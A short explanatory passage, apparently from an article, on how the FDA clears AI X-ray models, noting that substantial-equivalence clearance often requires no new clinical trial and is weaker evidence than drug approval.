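The maker of an X-ray model therefore has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which looks mainly for evidence that a product is safe and effective. The agency can also authorise planned changes to a model in advance, which deals with one of the ways models differ from drugs. But most AI devices reach the market because their makers show they are substantially equivalent to an existing product, which often requires no new clinical trial. New drugs usually have to succeed in controlled trials with patients, so FDA clearance of an X-ray model is often much weaker evidence than approval of a drug.
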